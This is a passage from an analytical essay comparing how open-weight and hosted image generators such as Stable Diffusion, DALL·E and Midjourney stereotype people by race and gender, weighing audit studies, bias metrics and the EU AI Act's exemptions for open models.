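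All of this assumes that the company uses its control well. Defenders of open release can reply that the public knows so much about stereotypes in Stable Diffusion because anyone could test it. Stability AI makes this case on its own behalf in *Stable Safety*, arguing that open models let researchers and authorities "look under the hood". Kapoor and colleagues add that the groups most likely to suffer harm are often underrepresented among developers, and that wider scrutiny has repeatedly found problems that developers missed. Open weights also let people decide for themselves what a fair picture looks like, which may matter to a school in Finland or a publisher in Nigeria that doesn't want to use a Californian company's idea of a normal doctor.

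Easy access distorts the evidence a little, because the model that is easiest to test will also have the most bad results reported about it. This may partly explain Stable Diffusion's reputation.

Another worry about a hosted default is that it reaches so many people. Kapoor and colleagues discuss monoculture, in which many applications depend on one model and so tend to fail in the same way. OpenAI reports 4 billion images a week. Suppose that 1% of them show someone at work, and that the share of those that fit a stereotype is one percentage point above a baseline. Most audits would overlook a skew that small, but it would produce 400,000 extra stereotyped pictures every week. An overcorrection would spread just as widely until the company reversed it.

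Open weights don't guarantee variety, however. Hundreds of models descend from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and may well share its skew unless somebody has trained it out of them. Kapoor and colleagues say only that open models "may" lead to more diverse behaviour. The worry about monoculture applies to any default that very many people use, including a popular download.

Some of the disagreement would go away if hosts gave auditors more access. A provider could return the rewritten prompt with every picture and keep retired versions running for researchers, and still be able to correct the service. Open release would still have the advantage of letting outsiders act on what they found by modifying the model themselves.

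### What open release adds to the risk

Kapoor and colleagues think debates about open models should focus on marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what closed models and older technology already make possible. They propose six steps for estimating it. An analyst identifies the threat, describes the risk without open models, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that only one covered all six.

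The framework is explicitly about intentional misuse, and stereotypes weren't among its seven cases, but much of it still applies to them. The "threat" is an ordinary person writing an ordinary prompt. The existing risk comes from stock photographs and image search, and the defence is mostly the judgement of whoever picks the picture.

The fourth step is the most useful because it compares the open model with what people would otherwise have used. If an open model produces 10,000 portraits of developers, 99% of them white, in place of portraits from a hosted service that would have been 70% white, it adds 2,900 portraits of white developers. If the hosted service's portraits would also have been 99% white, the open model adds none, no matter how far both are from the actual share in the workforce. So a test of Stable Diffusion alone can't show how much harm its open release did.

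Defending against stereotypes is quite different from defending against misuse. Kapoor and colleagues find that open models add considerable risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent, partly because users can fine-tune a model on a particular person and get round its safeguards. Someone who wants such images will remove any safeguard they can. An ordinary user, such as a teacher, doesn't want stereotypes and has no reason to undo a correction that comes with the download. A developer who corrects the weights before release can therefore help most ordinary users, even though anyone could reverse the correction. For stereotypes, the model's state at release may matter more than its resistance to tampering.

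The framework is worse at dealing with harm that accumulates. If ten developers released equally skewed generators one after another, each of the last nine would add very little to what people already have, so an analyst might pass them all, even if together they made skewed pictures far more common. Misuse such as fraud also produces incidents and victims that can be counted, whereas one portrait of a white software developer isn't an incident. The framework assesses the risk that open release adds, so someone worried about a dominant hosted service would have to reverse the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't by itself decide whether to release a model.

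### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act partially exempts open models, as Kapoor and colleagues note, and part of the exemption concerns bias. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation for regulators that describes the training data, including, where applicable, the methods for detecting identifiable biases. Developers must also give information to companies that build on their models. Those who publish a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both duties, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

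Outside auditors lose little through the exemption, because the technical documentation goes to regulators on request, not to the public. Regulators may lose more, because they can ask the maker of a hosted generator for its account of how it looked for bias, but the maker of an open generator may never have written one.

The Act also distinguishes a model from the system around it, a distinction that Basdevant and colleagues emphasise. A company that builds an app on downloaded weights has created its own system, which the exemption for the weights doesn't automatically cover. But the Act's strictest rules on examining data for bias apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and an app for making illustrations wouldn't normally be one. The Act doesn't require a generator's pictures of doctors to include a minimum share of women or of any ethnic group.

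## Tests of Stable Diffusion with ordinary prompts

Anyone could run Stable Diffusion as often as they liked, and in 2022 and 2023 several groups used it to see what kinds of people it depicts when a prompt doesn't describe them. The versions they tested are now old, so their findings may not all apply to current models. But researchers have since tried similar prompts on newer open-weight models and found some of the same patterns.

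### Ten descriptions and ten jobs

Bianchi and colleagues used version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion with its default settings. Their prompts began "A photo of the face of", and they generated 100 pictures for each prompt. Ten of the prompts described a person without naming a demographic group: an attractive, exotic, poor, seductive, emotional or "illegal" person, a terrorist, a thug, a person cleaning and a person stealing. Other wordings gave similar results, but asking for a face produced clearer pictures.

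For these ten prompts, the researchers described what they saw in the pictures without counting anything. "A person cleaning" returned only faces with stereotypically feminine features. "A terrorist" returned brown faces with dark hair and beards, and "an attractive person" returned faces close to a white ideal, with features such as blue eyes, pale skin or long, straight hair. Readers can partly check these observations because the paper includes ten randomly chosen pictures from the 100 for each prompt.

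For jobs they did count, since the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the race and sex of workers in each occupation. CLIP classed 99% of the software developers as white, compared with 56% in the American figures for 2021, and it classed every nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant as female. With 100 pictures, chance alone can't explain the result for developers. If someone had generated thousands more, the white share would very probably have stayed above 94%.

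In American statistics, cooks are more likely than chefs to be white, but Stable Diffusion's pictures showed mostly non-white cooks and mostly white chefs. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks. A generator that only exaggerated real differences would have made the cooks whiter, so Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the pictures reflect a job's prestige as well as its demographics. This is one pair of jobs, but the wider pattern is consistent with it. Pilots and software developers were whiter and more male in the pictures than in the statistics, and housekeepers were less white and more female.

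Ten jobs are too few to show how much Stable Diffusion exaggerates imbalances on average, especially as the researchers chose some of them because they were already known to be unbalanced. Choosing jobs this way is sensible for finding out whether amplification happens at all, but poor for estimating how common it is. In a small slip, the paper's appendix lists ten occupations but leaves out software developer, the source of the paper's best-known number.

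### How a picture came to count as white

Nobody can ask an invented person how they identify, so Bianchi and colleagues needed a rule for sorting the faces. It worked like this:

1. They took photographs from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender. For race they used Asian, Black and white people with neutral expressions. For gender they used 75 men and 75 women, with 25 of each race.
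2. They ran each photograph through CLIP, which turned it into a long list of numbers, or vector.
3. They averaged the vectors in each group, which gave one vector for "white", one for "female" and so on.
4. They ran each generated picture through CLIP too, and assigned it to the group whose average was closest.

If $f(x)$ is CLIP's vector for picture $x$, and group $g$ has $n_g$ photographs, the rule is

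$$\bar{v}_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i=1}^{n_g} f(x_i), \qquad \hat{g}(x) = \arg\max_g \cos\big(f(x), \bar{v}_g\big)$$

The cosine measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction, and 1 means exactly the same direction.

This rule assigns every picture to the group with the highest score, however narrow the margin. A face that scores 0.71 for white and 0.70 for Asian counts as white, just like one that scores 0.90 and 0.50. The rule has no "can't tell" option and no average for Latino, South Asian or mixed-race people, so their faces have to go to one of the three groups. It would also assign a race to a picture with no person in it, so the researchers had to remove by hand the roughly 20% of "taxi driver" pictures that showed a taxi but no driver.

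Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP's text encoder to process the prompt, and the researchers used CLIP's image encoder to analyze the resulting images. They see this overlap as an advantage, because they wanted to know how the model itself represents people and thought it impossible to find the "true" race of a generated face. But they then compare CLIP's results with statistics on how real workers describe themselves, and for that comparison it matters whether the results match a person's judgment. If CLIP associates office clothes with white men, a picture of a developer could end up nearer the white average largely because of the clothes, not the face.

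*BiasIG* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP on 1,000 generated pictures labelled by ten trained annotators, and CLIP identified the person's race correctly only 71.4% of the time. If it did equally badly on the software developers, and every error was a non-white face labelled white, then about 29 of the 99 "white" developers weren't white, which leaves 70 who were. That is still well above 56, so the skew would remain even under this very unfavourable assumption, but the description "nearly all white" might not hold.

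CLIP is probably better than that on clear cases. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports that CLIP was 95–96% accurate on race and more than 99% accurate on gender. That test used faces generated from prompts such as "a group of three Black women" and treated the prompt as the correct label. A generator may well produce especially typical faces when the prompt specifies race. An audit of "a software developer" uses prompts that mention no race, and the resulting faces may be more ambiguous.

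### Front doors and kitchens

The test of household objects used nearly the same rule. For each object, the researchers generated 100 pictures from a plain prompt, such as "a front door", and then pictures of the same object in North America, Asia and Africa. They averaged the pictures for each continent and checked which average each plain-prompt picture was closest to. The North American average was closest for 99% of front doors and armchairs, 96% of kitchens and all of the backyards.

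The test compares Stable Diffusion's default door with other doors it generated, rather than with real ones, so it shows only that the default looks like the model's door for "North America". Europe wasn't an option, so a door that looked typically Dutch would probably have counted as North American, and "Western" may be a safer description of the default than "American". The pictures for "Africa" differed most from the default and often suggested poverty, which is easy to see in the printed examples.

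### Prompts written against the stereotype

Bianchi and colleagues found that adding words to a plain prompt sometimes corrected the stereotype it produced. Adding "from diverse cultures" made pictures of software developers and flight attendants more varied. It did little for prompts containing "exotic" or "terrorist", perhaps because Stable Diffusion had learned to associate "diverse" with being different from white Americans.

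More specific corrections also failed. The prompt "a white poor person" produced mostly dark-skinned people, some with a feature such as blue eyes, and many of the people generated for "a white terrorist" had long beards. Asking for an African man's "fancy house" produced the same kind of simple or broken-down building as asking for his mansion. When the researchers asked for "a wealthy African man and his house", the man wore a suit but the house did not change.

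They conclude that the model can't separate poverty from Blackness whatever the prompt. That is too strong, because they tried only a handful of wordings and reported the results as "most" or "many", with a few random pictures of each house. Early generators also misread prompts in general, and often attached a description to the wrong part of a picture. To tell a stereotype from a general misreading, you would want two equally difficult prompts, only one of which goes against the stereotype.

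Luo and colleagues found that the models they tested failed to draw "one East Asian husband with one White wife" but could draw a White husband with an East Asian wife. A general lack of skill would affect both prompts about equally, so something in the training must favour one pairing. They also noticed that a correction can create a new problem. SDXL Turbo, a faster descendant of Stable Diffusion, showed women in 51% of its pictures for "tennis player", but in only 22% when the prompt specified a South Asian tennis player.

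Bianchi and colleagues defend their heavy reliance on examples. They argue that generators were new and poorly understood, so it made sense to explore before deciding what to count. They also cite research suggesting that vivid examples often raise awareness of a risk more than statistics do, and they wanted to offset the attractive, hand-picked pictures on the sites where people use these tools.

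The first reason is good, because nobody would have thought in advance to count suits. The second is more problematic, because a vivid example persuades people whether or not it is typical. Choosing the printed pictures at random helps, but the researchers still chose the prompts. A picture of a hut in response to "mansion" proves that the failure happens but not how often, and a claim about stereotypes "at large scale" requires evidence of frequency.

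### "A person", and women from different countries

Ghosh and Caliskan examined what Stable Diffusion 2.1 draws when given an even simpler prompt, "a person". Their 136 prompts each began "a front-facing photo of" and named a "person", "man", "woman" or "person of nonbinary gender", either alone or with one of six continents or 27 countries. They generated 50 pictures per prompt, or 6,800 in total.

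One study of Stable Diffusion compared every picture for one prompt with every picture for another, 2,500 pairs in all, and averaged their CLIP similarity, without sorting the faces into groups. Pictures for "person" were most similar to those for "man" (0.64), followed by "woman" (0.59) and "person of nonbinary gender" (0.41). Among the continents, they were most similar to pictures for Europe (0.71) and North America (0.68), and much less similar to those for Africa and Asia (both a little over 0.4).

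The gap between continents is large, and the researchers confirmed by eye that the default faces were light-skinned. The gap between men and women is only 0.05 and is hard to interpret, because an average similarity doesn't show how many of the 50 people were men. For Bangladesh, Mexico and Egypt, the default person was closer to the woman than to the man.

Pictures of "a person from Oceania" looked like pictures of Australians (0.77) and New Zealanders (0.74), and far less like pictures of people from Papua New Guinea (0.31). Ghosh and Caliskan see this as an erasure of Indigenous people. Australia has more people than the rest of Oceania put together, so a population baseline would predict some lean towards it, but not one this strong. Ghosh and Caliskan also found that pictures of people from Papua New Guinea, Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Egypt varied much less among themselves than pictures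 of Americans or Germans. This is a different kind of stereotype, in which everyone from a country looks alike.

Ghosh's team noticed by accident that Stable Diffusion's safety filter kept replacing pictures of women from some countries with black squares. The pattern "sort of hit us in the face", Ghosh said in an account by the University of Washington. The team then ran the pictures through a detector for sexual content, which scores how "sexy" and how "neutral" an image is.

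| Country named in the prompt | Average "neutral" score | Average "sexy" score |
|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Colombia | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| Peru | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Mexico | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| India | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| United States | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Egypt | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Britain | 0.89 | 0.16 |
| Ethiopia | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| Japan | 0.90 | 0.13 |

Ghosh and Caliskan treat a picture as unsafe if its "sexy" score is higher than its "neutral" one. On average, only pictures of women from the four Latin American countries in the table meet that test, although the paper's title refers to women of colour. Egypt scores below the United States, and Ethiopia and Japan score below Britain. The researchers also describe a difference that the detector may have missed. Pictures of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Indian and Egyptian women, like those of Latin American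 women, drew attention to the body.

The exact scores may be unreliable, because several pairs add up to more than 1, which shouldn't happen if the detector divides one probability among separate categories. The true scores for Latin America are probably higher than these, because the safety filter had already withheld 17 of the 150 pictures for Venezuela, Colombia and Peru, and earlier work had found that the detector misses images that people consider sexual. Neither BiasIG nor the other 2026 benchmark below repeats this test, so it is unclear how newer models would score.

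### Bloomberg's 5,000 faces

In 2023 two Bloomberg reporters, Dina Bass and Leonardo Nicoletti, brought the subject to a much larger audience. They used Stable Diffusion to make pictures of workers in 14 jobs, seven well paid and seven badly paid, and of people connected with crime. According to *Stable Biases*, a newsletter's summary of the work, they made 300 pictures for each job and used three keywords for crime. If they also made 300 for each keyword, the total was 5,100, which fits the "more than 5,000" Bass mentions in a Marketplace interview, *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023).

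Stable Diffusion's images of well-paid jobs showed mostly lighter-skinned men. Women and people with darker skin appeared more often in images of low-paid jobs, and prompts about crime also tended to produce people with darker skin. Women made up about 3% of the pictured judges, or roughly nine images in 300, compared with 34% of actual American judges.

The reporters averaged the skin colour in each picture, which avoided some of the problems with racial categories because nobody had to decide the race of each face. But the average depends on the lighting as well as the person, and there are no official figures to compare it with because labour statistics don't record skin colour.

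Another weakness, which Bass acknowledged, is that American job statistics are "not a perfect comparison" for Stable Diffusion, because it learned from pictures from all over the world. Bianchi and colleagues' comparison has the same weakness. *BAFIS* (2026) tested newer generators with German prompts and compared the results with German employment figures for 2024. Unlike earlier work with American figures, it found no increase in gender bias relative to the German figures. The language and the generators were different too, so this doesn't prove that the American baseline was at fault. Still, nobody should assume that a generator that exaggerates American job statistics will also exaggerate other countries'.

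### Jobs and gender in newer open-weight models

*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that some stereotyping has persisted. It tested SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5, both successors to the version Bianchi and colleagues used, along with FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image. The study generated 66,240 pictures covering 92 jobs. Some prompts named only the job, while others also put the worker in a suitable place or an irrelevant one, such as a supermarket or a park. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then recorded what was in each picture.

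The table gives the share of pictures that showed the more common gender, over all three kinds of prompt.

| Job | Gender | SDXL | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | FLUX.1 | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Women | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Flight attendant | Women | 100% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Housekeeper | Women | 100% | 95% | 86% | 100% |
| Engineer | Men | 98% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Scientist | Men | 83% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

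The top three rows are the jobs for which the 2022 images showed only women, and very little has changed since. FLUX.1 now draws a male housekeeper about one time in seven, but Qwen-Image, from a different company and country, never does. Placing the worker in a supermarket also makes little difference. For nurses, the share of women varies by only a few percentage points across the three kinds of prompt.

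These are some of the most stable associations that Kolli and colleagues found among more than 96,000, so they don't describe a typical job. The researchers also measured how concentrated the pictures were overall. Their score is

$$BI = 1 - \frac{H}{\log k}$$

where $H$ is the Shannon entropy of the pictures over $k$ possible labels. It is 0 if the labels are evenly spread and 1 if every picture has the same one.

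According to the abstract, pictures become more concentrated when the setting has nothing to do with the job, with the score rising from 0.452 to 0.499. That is true only if all the jobs are pooled before scoring. If each job is scored separately and the scores are then averaged, the result falls from 0.724 to 0.694. The two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, a model might draw only women as nurses and only men as mechanics. Each job would score 1, but the two together would be evenly split and score 0. If the model then drew 80% men for both jobs in a supermarket, each job would score 0.28, and so would the two together. The combined score would rise because the jobs had become more alike, even though the gender split within each job had become less extreme.

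An irrelevant setting slightly weakens the stereotype for each job and moves the images of different jobs towards a common default. For gender in jobs such as nursing, the weakening is too small to make a practical difference.

Progress between versions has also been uneven. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 100 pictures for each of 20 jobs with four versions of Stable Diffusion. The share of men was 77% in versions 1.5 and 2.1, rose to 81% in SDXL and fell to 70% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. At least 97% of the programmers pictured by every version were men, though 22% of American programmers are women.

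Their pictures also had too many men in jobs that mostly women do. In SDXL, only 31% of hair stylists were women, against 92% in the American workforce. This looks like a general tendency to draw men, not a stereotype of hairdressing, but it may partly come from the set-up. Gupta and Brown ran every model at 512 by 512 pixels, a quarter of SDXL's usual number. They also set their classifier, DeepFace, to return a gender even if it couldn't find a face. One of them checked 50 pictures by hand and agreed with DeepFace on 48, which supports the overall share of men but is weak evidence for the figure in any one job.

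### Race in newer open-weight models

The evidence on race is more mixed. BiasIG covers eight open-weight models from 2022 to 2024, with 47,040 prompts and eight pictures per prompt. To avoid relying on CLIP, Luo and colleagues trained a larger model on 195,028 real faces until it agreed with their annotators on race 98.6% of the time.

They repeated one of the prompts from 2022, "an attractive person":

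| Model | White | Female | Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 79% | 90% | 99% |
| SDXL | 95% | 69% | 100% |
| Stable Cascade | 92% | 85% | 100% |
| Playground 2.5 | 98% | 65% | 100% |
| PixArt-Σ | 100% | 83% | 100% |

Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest of the five models, depicts the smallest share of white people. The four newer models depict almost only young white people. A result of 100% is hard to defend even without a baseline.

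For prompts such as jobs, Luo and colleagues do have a baseline, and they summarise each model in a single score. SDXL gets 89 out of 100 and Stable Diffusion 1.5 gets 87, with higher scores meaning less bias. These sound like good marks, but the formula is very generous. It takes the cosine between the shares in the pictures, $p$, and the shares in the baseline, $q$, and rescales it:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p \cdot q}{\lVert p \rVert \, \lVert q \rVert} + 1\right)$$

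Shares can't be negative, so the score can't fall below 50. If a job is half women and a model draws only men, the model still scores 85. The software developer images from 2022, sorted into white and non-white, would score 90, which is better than any of the eight models' overall scores. A difference of two or three points is therefore bigger than it looks, and a model can score 89 and still stereotype heavily.

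Another of their measures is more useful, because it helps to explain where the skew comes from. A model might draw too many white people simply because it saw few pictures of anyone else. In that case it should do so for "a rich person" and "a poor person" alike. If it draws too many white people for "rich" and too few for "poor", it must have learned to link race with wealth. Luo and colleagues start at 0.5 and adjust the score for each such pair of prompts by

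$$\alpha = k\left[(p - p')^2 + (q - q')^2\right]$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are a group's shares in the pictures for the favourable and unfavourable prompt, $p'$ and $q'$ are the baselines, and $k$ is a weight. The formula adds $\alpha$ if the two errors go in opposite directions and subtracts it if they go in the same direction.

All eight models score between 0.625 and 0.657, on the side of learned links. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is in the middle at 0.640, so the newer models show no clear improvement. These scores fit what Bianchi and colleagues saw by eye when they asked for pictures of a poor person. They also suggest that adding more pictures of under-represented groups wouldn't be enough, because what those pictures showed would matter too.

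The best-known result from 2022, that 99% of the software developers pictured were white against 56% in reality, may no longer hold. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared several recent generators with US census data. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo was the furthest from the census overall and drew too few Hispanic people for every type of prompt. But "a software developer" was one of the more accurate prompts, with a total variation distance of 0.25 for the models taken together. This measure is half the sum of the gaps between the shares in the pictures and the real ones. The 2022 figures would give a distance of 0.43 for a single model.

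Gupta and Brown found that the share of faces labelled white across their 20 jobs rose from 57% in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 62% in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. They classified the faces with DeepFace, which *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) found tended to over-label generated faces as white in four of six occupations. A constant bias would raise all of the percentages without creating a trend, but newer versions produce pictures in a different style, and DeepFace may not treat both styles alike. Because the rise is only five points, such a difference could matter.

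ContextBias provides much stronger evidence that nurses are still depicted as women than it does for any claim about how light or dark their skin is. Kolli and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's readings of the images with what the prompts had asked for. Gender matched at least 99% of the time for all four generators, while skin tone matched 100% of the time for Qwen-Image, about 73% for the two versions of Stable Diffusion and only 50% for FLUX.1. Some of those mismatches may have occurred because the generator ignored the prompt, not because GPT-5-mini misread the image.

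## Tests that compare open-weight and hosted generators

In some tests, hosted services drew a more varied range of people than Stable Diffusion, and in others a less varied one. The results conflict partly because a hosted service is a model plus whatever the provider has added around it, and the researchers didn't all test the same parts.

### DALL·E's selected examples

After testing Stable Diffusion in 2022, Bianchi and colleagues tried similar prompts on DALL·E. They don't say how they accessed it, but they mention the "first page of results", which suggests they used OpenAI's website. Their occupation prompts produced images with a range of skin tones and a mix of masculine and feminine features.

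Other prompts gave worse results. "An African man standing next to a house" produced a simpler, more worn-down house than the same prompt with "American". When one prompt put both men next to a house, the house looked American and was in good condition. For "a disabled woman leading a meeting", DALL·E drew a visibly disabled woman listening to someone else. The woman led the meeting when the prompt said "blonde" instead of "disabled".

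The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how often DALL·E failed on such prompts. All of them appeared on the first page, however, so the failures were easy to get. The researchers also gave no count for the good result on occupations. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI had dealt with occupations because computer scientists had studied them most. The test shows that OpenAI's safeguards had gaps, but it can't show which system stereotyped more overall.

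### DALL·E 2 through the API

Two larger studies from 2023 found that DALL·E 2 was often worse than Stable Diffusion on occupations. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) compared DALL·E 2 with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, using prompts such as "Photo portrait of a laboratory technician" for 146 occupations. Each system made 210 pictures for the laboratory technician.

The researchers didn't want to assign a race or gender to invented people, so they compared the occupational portraits with other generated portraits. They made 2,040 portraits for this comparison from 68 prompts that combined gender and ethnicity words, such as "Black woman". A model that answers questions about images turned each portrait into a vector, and a clustering program sorted the vectors into groups of similar portraits. For example, one group came mostly from prompts for white men and another mostly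 from prompts for Black women. The researchers then placed each occupational portrait in the group it most resembled.

Varied portraits should spread over many groups. With 12 groups, the Shannon entropy (scaled so that 1 means an even spread) was 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 0.52 for Stable Diffusion 2 and 0.38 for DALL·E 2. The next table uses 24 groups and gives the share of portraits that fell into groups associated with women.

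| Occupations, ranked by share of women | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL·E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Highest fifth | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

These groups are mixed, so the share of pictures in them isn't exactly the share of women. But captions generated by a program put the models in the same order. Among the captions that mentioned a gender, 20% of DALL·E 2's mentioned a woman, compared with 33% and 38% for the two versions of Stable Diffusion. The order was the same for race. In the occupations with the most Black workers, where 22.1% of the workforce was Black, 4.5% of DALL·E 2's pictures fell into groups associated with Black people, compared with 16.8% for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

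Naik and Nushi also used the API for DALL·E 2, and ran Stable Diffusion 1 from its public code. They kept the first 50 pictures of people for each prompt and had three paid workers label each one. For the prompt "person", 70% of DALL·E 2's pictures showed men, while 66% of Stable Diffusion's showed women. At least 70% of the people were white in both cases. DALL·E 2 drew no Black workers at all in 72% of the occupations, and Stable Diffusion drew none in 37%. (With 50 pictures, "none" doesn't quite mean never. A generator that draws Black people 6% of the time would still return none in about one set of 50 out of 22.)

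Naik and Nushi asked DALL·E 2 for "a portrait of" each worker and Stable Diffusion for "a photo of" each worker, because those phrases gave the best faces. "Portrait" may produce a more formal, old-fashioned picture, so some of the gap between the two systems could come from that word.

DALL·E 2 had more skewed defaults than Stable Diffusion, but it was more accurate when the prompt named a gender. Stable Diffusion drew a woman 53% of the time for "a male receptionist" and 60% of the time for "a male administrative assistant". DALL·E 2's error rates on prompts of this kind were mostly around 5%.

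### Whether OpenAI's diversity measure was active

In July 2022, before any of these studies came out, OpenAI announced a technique for making DALL·E 2's pictures of people more diverse. Many outsiders guessed that it worked by adding words to the prompt. If the technique ran on the website but not on the API, that would explain why varied workers appeared in Bianchi and colleagues' images but not in those from the other two studies.

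None of the three studies settles this. Luccioni and colleagues say they couldn't control for hidden changes to the prompt, or even be sure they were using the same model from day to day. Naik and Nushi say they used the API but say nothing about the measure.

More than 97% of DALL·E 2's portraits of CEOs and directors fell into the group for white men. But when the prompt named a gender and an ethnicity, DALL·E 2's portraits spread almost as evenly over the 12 groups as Stable Diffusion's did (0.93, against 0.95 and 0.96). DALL·E 2 could therefore draw many kinds of people when the prompt specified them. If OpenAI's software had added "woman" or "Black" to even one CEO prompt in ten, the share in the white male group should have been nearer 90% than 97%.

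So the measure was probably off for these prompts, or acted too rarely to have much effect. It may also not have worked by adding words, or the phrase "photo portrait" may not have triggered it. The claim that it worked on the website rests on a few pages of results that nobody counted.

### Doctors, surgeons and a possible overcorrection

Medical researchers have run many of the later comparisons, because they have good statistics on their own profession. In *Unmasking bias in artificial intelligence*, Choi, Chung and Sun (2026) used DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.0 and Stable Diffusion 3.0 to generate pictures of critical care physicians. Between 20 July and 16 August 2024, they made 300 pictures with each system for adult care and 300 for children's care. Two of them classified the sex and race of each figure by eye. They compared the results with the American workforce of fully qualified specialists.

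| | Real physicians | DALL·E 3 | Midjourney 6.0 | Stable Diffusion 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, adult care | 27.3% | 78.3% | 9.3% | 19.7% |
| Women, children's care | 49.6% | 77.3% | 20.7% | 60.3% |
| Non-white, adult care | 45.6% | 90.0% | 43.3% | 40.7% |
| Non-white, children's care | 36.5% | 88.3% | 53.0% | 46.0% |

Stable Diffusion is closest to the real figure in three of the four rows, and DALL·E 3 is furthest from it in three. DALL·E 3 does better when the baseline is an equal split between men and women. Its pictures of adult care, with 78.3% women, are slightly closer to that split than Stable Diffusion's, with 19.7%.

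DALL·E 3's figures barely change between the two specialties. Only Midjourney and Stable Diffusion drew more women in children's care, although the journal's summary attributes this to the models in general. If a model relied on what it had learned about doctors, the word "paediatric" would probably change its output, as it did for those two. One would expect a nearly constant mix if a separate program were choosing the people, and ChatGPT does rewrite prompts for DALL·E 3. Choi and colleagues think a fairness adjustment is a possible cause, but note that the mechanism isn't public.

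The paper doesn't state how each system was accessed. Its "Stable Diffusion 3.0" could have been a local copy or a hosted service with its own filters, and the two might produce different images.

Choi and colleagues also summarise an earlier study of surgeons, published in JAMA Surgery. Midjourney and Stable Diffusion exaggerated the existing imbalance among surgeons, while DALL·E roughly matched it. Choi and colleagues describe the OpenAI system as DALL·E 3, but the study tested DALL·E 2. Its good result may not contradict the two API studies, because most surgeons are men, and a generator that draws few women in any occupation will look fairly accurate on surgeons. The test would also need to include a specialty with many women to distinguish accuracy from a general tendency to draw men.

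### What Midjourney shows about hosting

Midjourney is available only as a hosted service, so its maker could change the defaults for every user at once. In March 2024, women made up 8% of the doctors in Midjourney's images, compared with 38% of American physicians (Lee, Morcos and colleagues, 2024, *Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians*). This suggests that the company hadn't changed the defaults, or that any changes had little effect on gender.

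The same study tested four other consumer platforms in February 2024, with 200 pictures from each. All the prompts asked for a doctor or physician "in the United States".

| Platform | Women | White |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 21% | 90% |
| Imagine AI Art Generator | 0% | 95% |
| Jasper Art | 3% | 54% |
| Midjourney | 8% | 79% |
| Runway | 6% | 92% |
| American physicians | 38% | 63% |

Jasper's images of doctors showed a smaller share of white people than in reality but almost no women, so a service can vary race without varying gender. Lee and colleagues don't say whether they used DALL·E 2 through OpenAI's website. If they did, their DALL·E 2 figure means that OpenAI's diversity measure had very little effect on the website's images of doctors by early 2024. That would weaken the idea that the website produced varied images and the API didn't.

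The five platforms may not all have run closed models. Runway had worked on Stable Diffusion, and a small company can build an app on downloaded weights. Testing consumer apps means testing services, which can include open-weight models without the researchers knowing.

Midjourney did better on some other prompts. In January 2024, Gisselbaek, Minsart and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the stereotypes*, made 600 pictures of anaesthesiologists with Midjourney 5.1 and 600 with ChatGPT. Women made up 20.6% of Midjourney's and 28.3% of ChatGPT's, against 29.8% of the members of the American professional society. White people made up 83.0% and 64.2%, against 61.1% of the members. (The paper calls the second system "ChatGPT DALL-E2", although ChatGPT was using DALL·E 3 by then.)

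ChatGPT nearly matches the overall workforce on these averages, but its images show a strong link between race and rank. White people made up 96.0% of its heads of department but only 43.8% of its obstetric anaesthesiologists. Midjourney's figures for the same two roles were 87.9% and 91.6%.

Prompt wording also seems to matter a lot. Choi and colleagues found that Midjourney 6.0 depicted too few women as critical care physicians, but they report that an earlier study of the same specialty and version found too many. They suggest that differences in the prompts or the workforce data may explain the discrepancy. If changing the prompt can reverse the result for one version of one system, a single prompt is a weak basis for ranking several systems.

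Other hosted services differ greatly from each other. Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025) generated 9,060 pictures of patients with 29 diseases for *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients by artificial intelligence*. White people made up 87% of the patients in Adobe Firefly's pictures, 78% in Midjourney's, 68% in Bing's and 28% in Meta Imagine's, compared with 20% of real patients in the pooled medical data.

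Meta came closest on race, but Meta and Adobe drew both men and women with diseases that only one sex can have, such as prostate cancer. Wiegand and colleagues suspect that attempts to balance the sexes caused these errors. If so, crude corrections can do harm when a disease doesn't affect all groups equally. Midjourney made some of the same errors, but it got the basic facts right for nine of the 14 diseases with a distinctive pattern of age, sex or race, more than any other service. Adobe got them right for only two.

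Adobe and Meta differ by 59 percentage points, so the result of comparing a hosted service with open-weight models would depend on which host the researcher picked.

### Pictures that take no side

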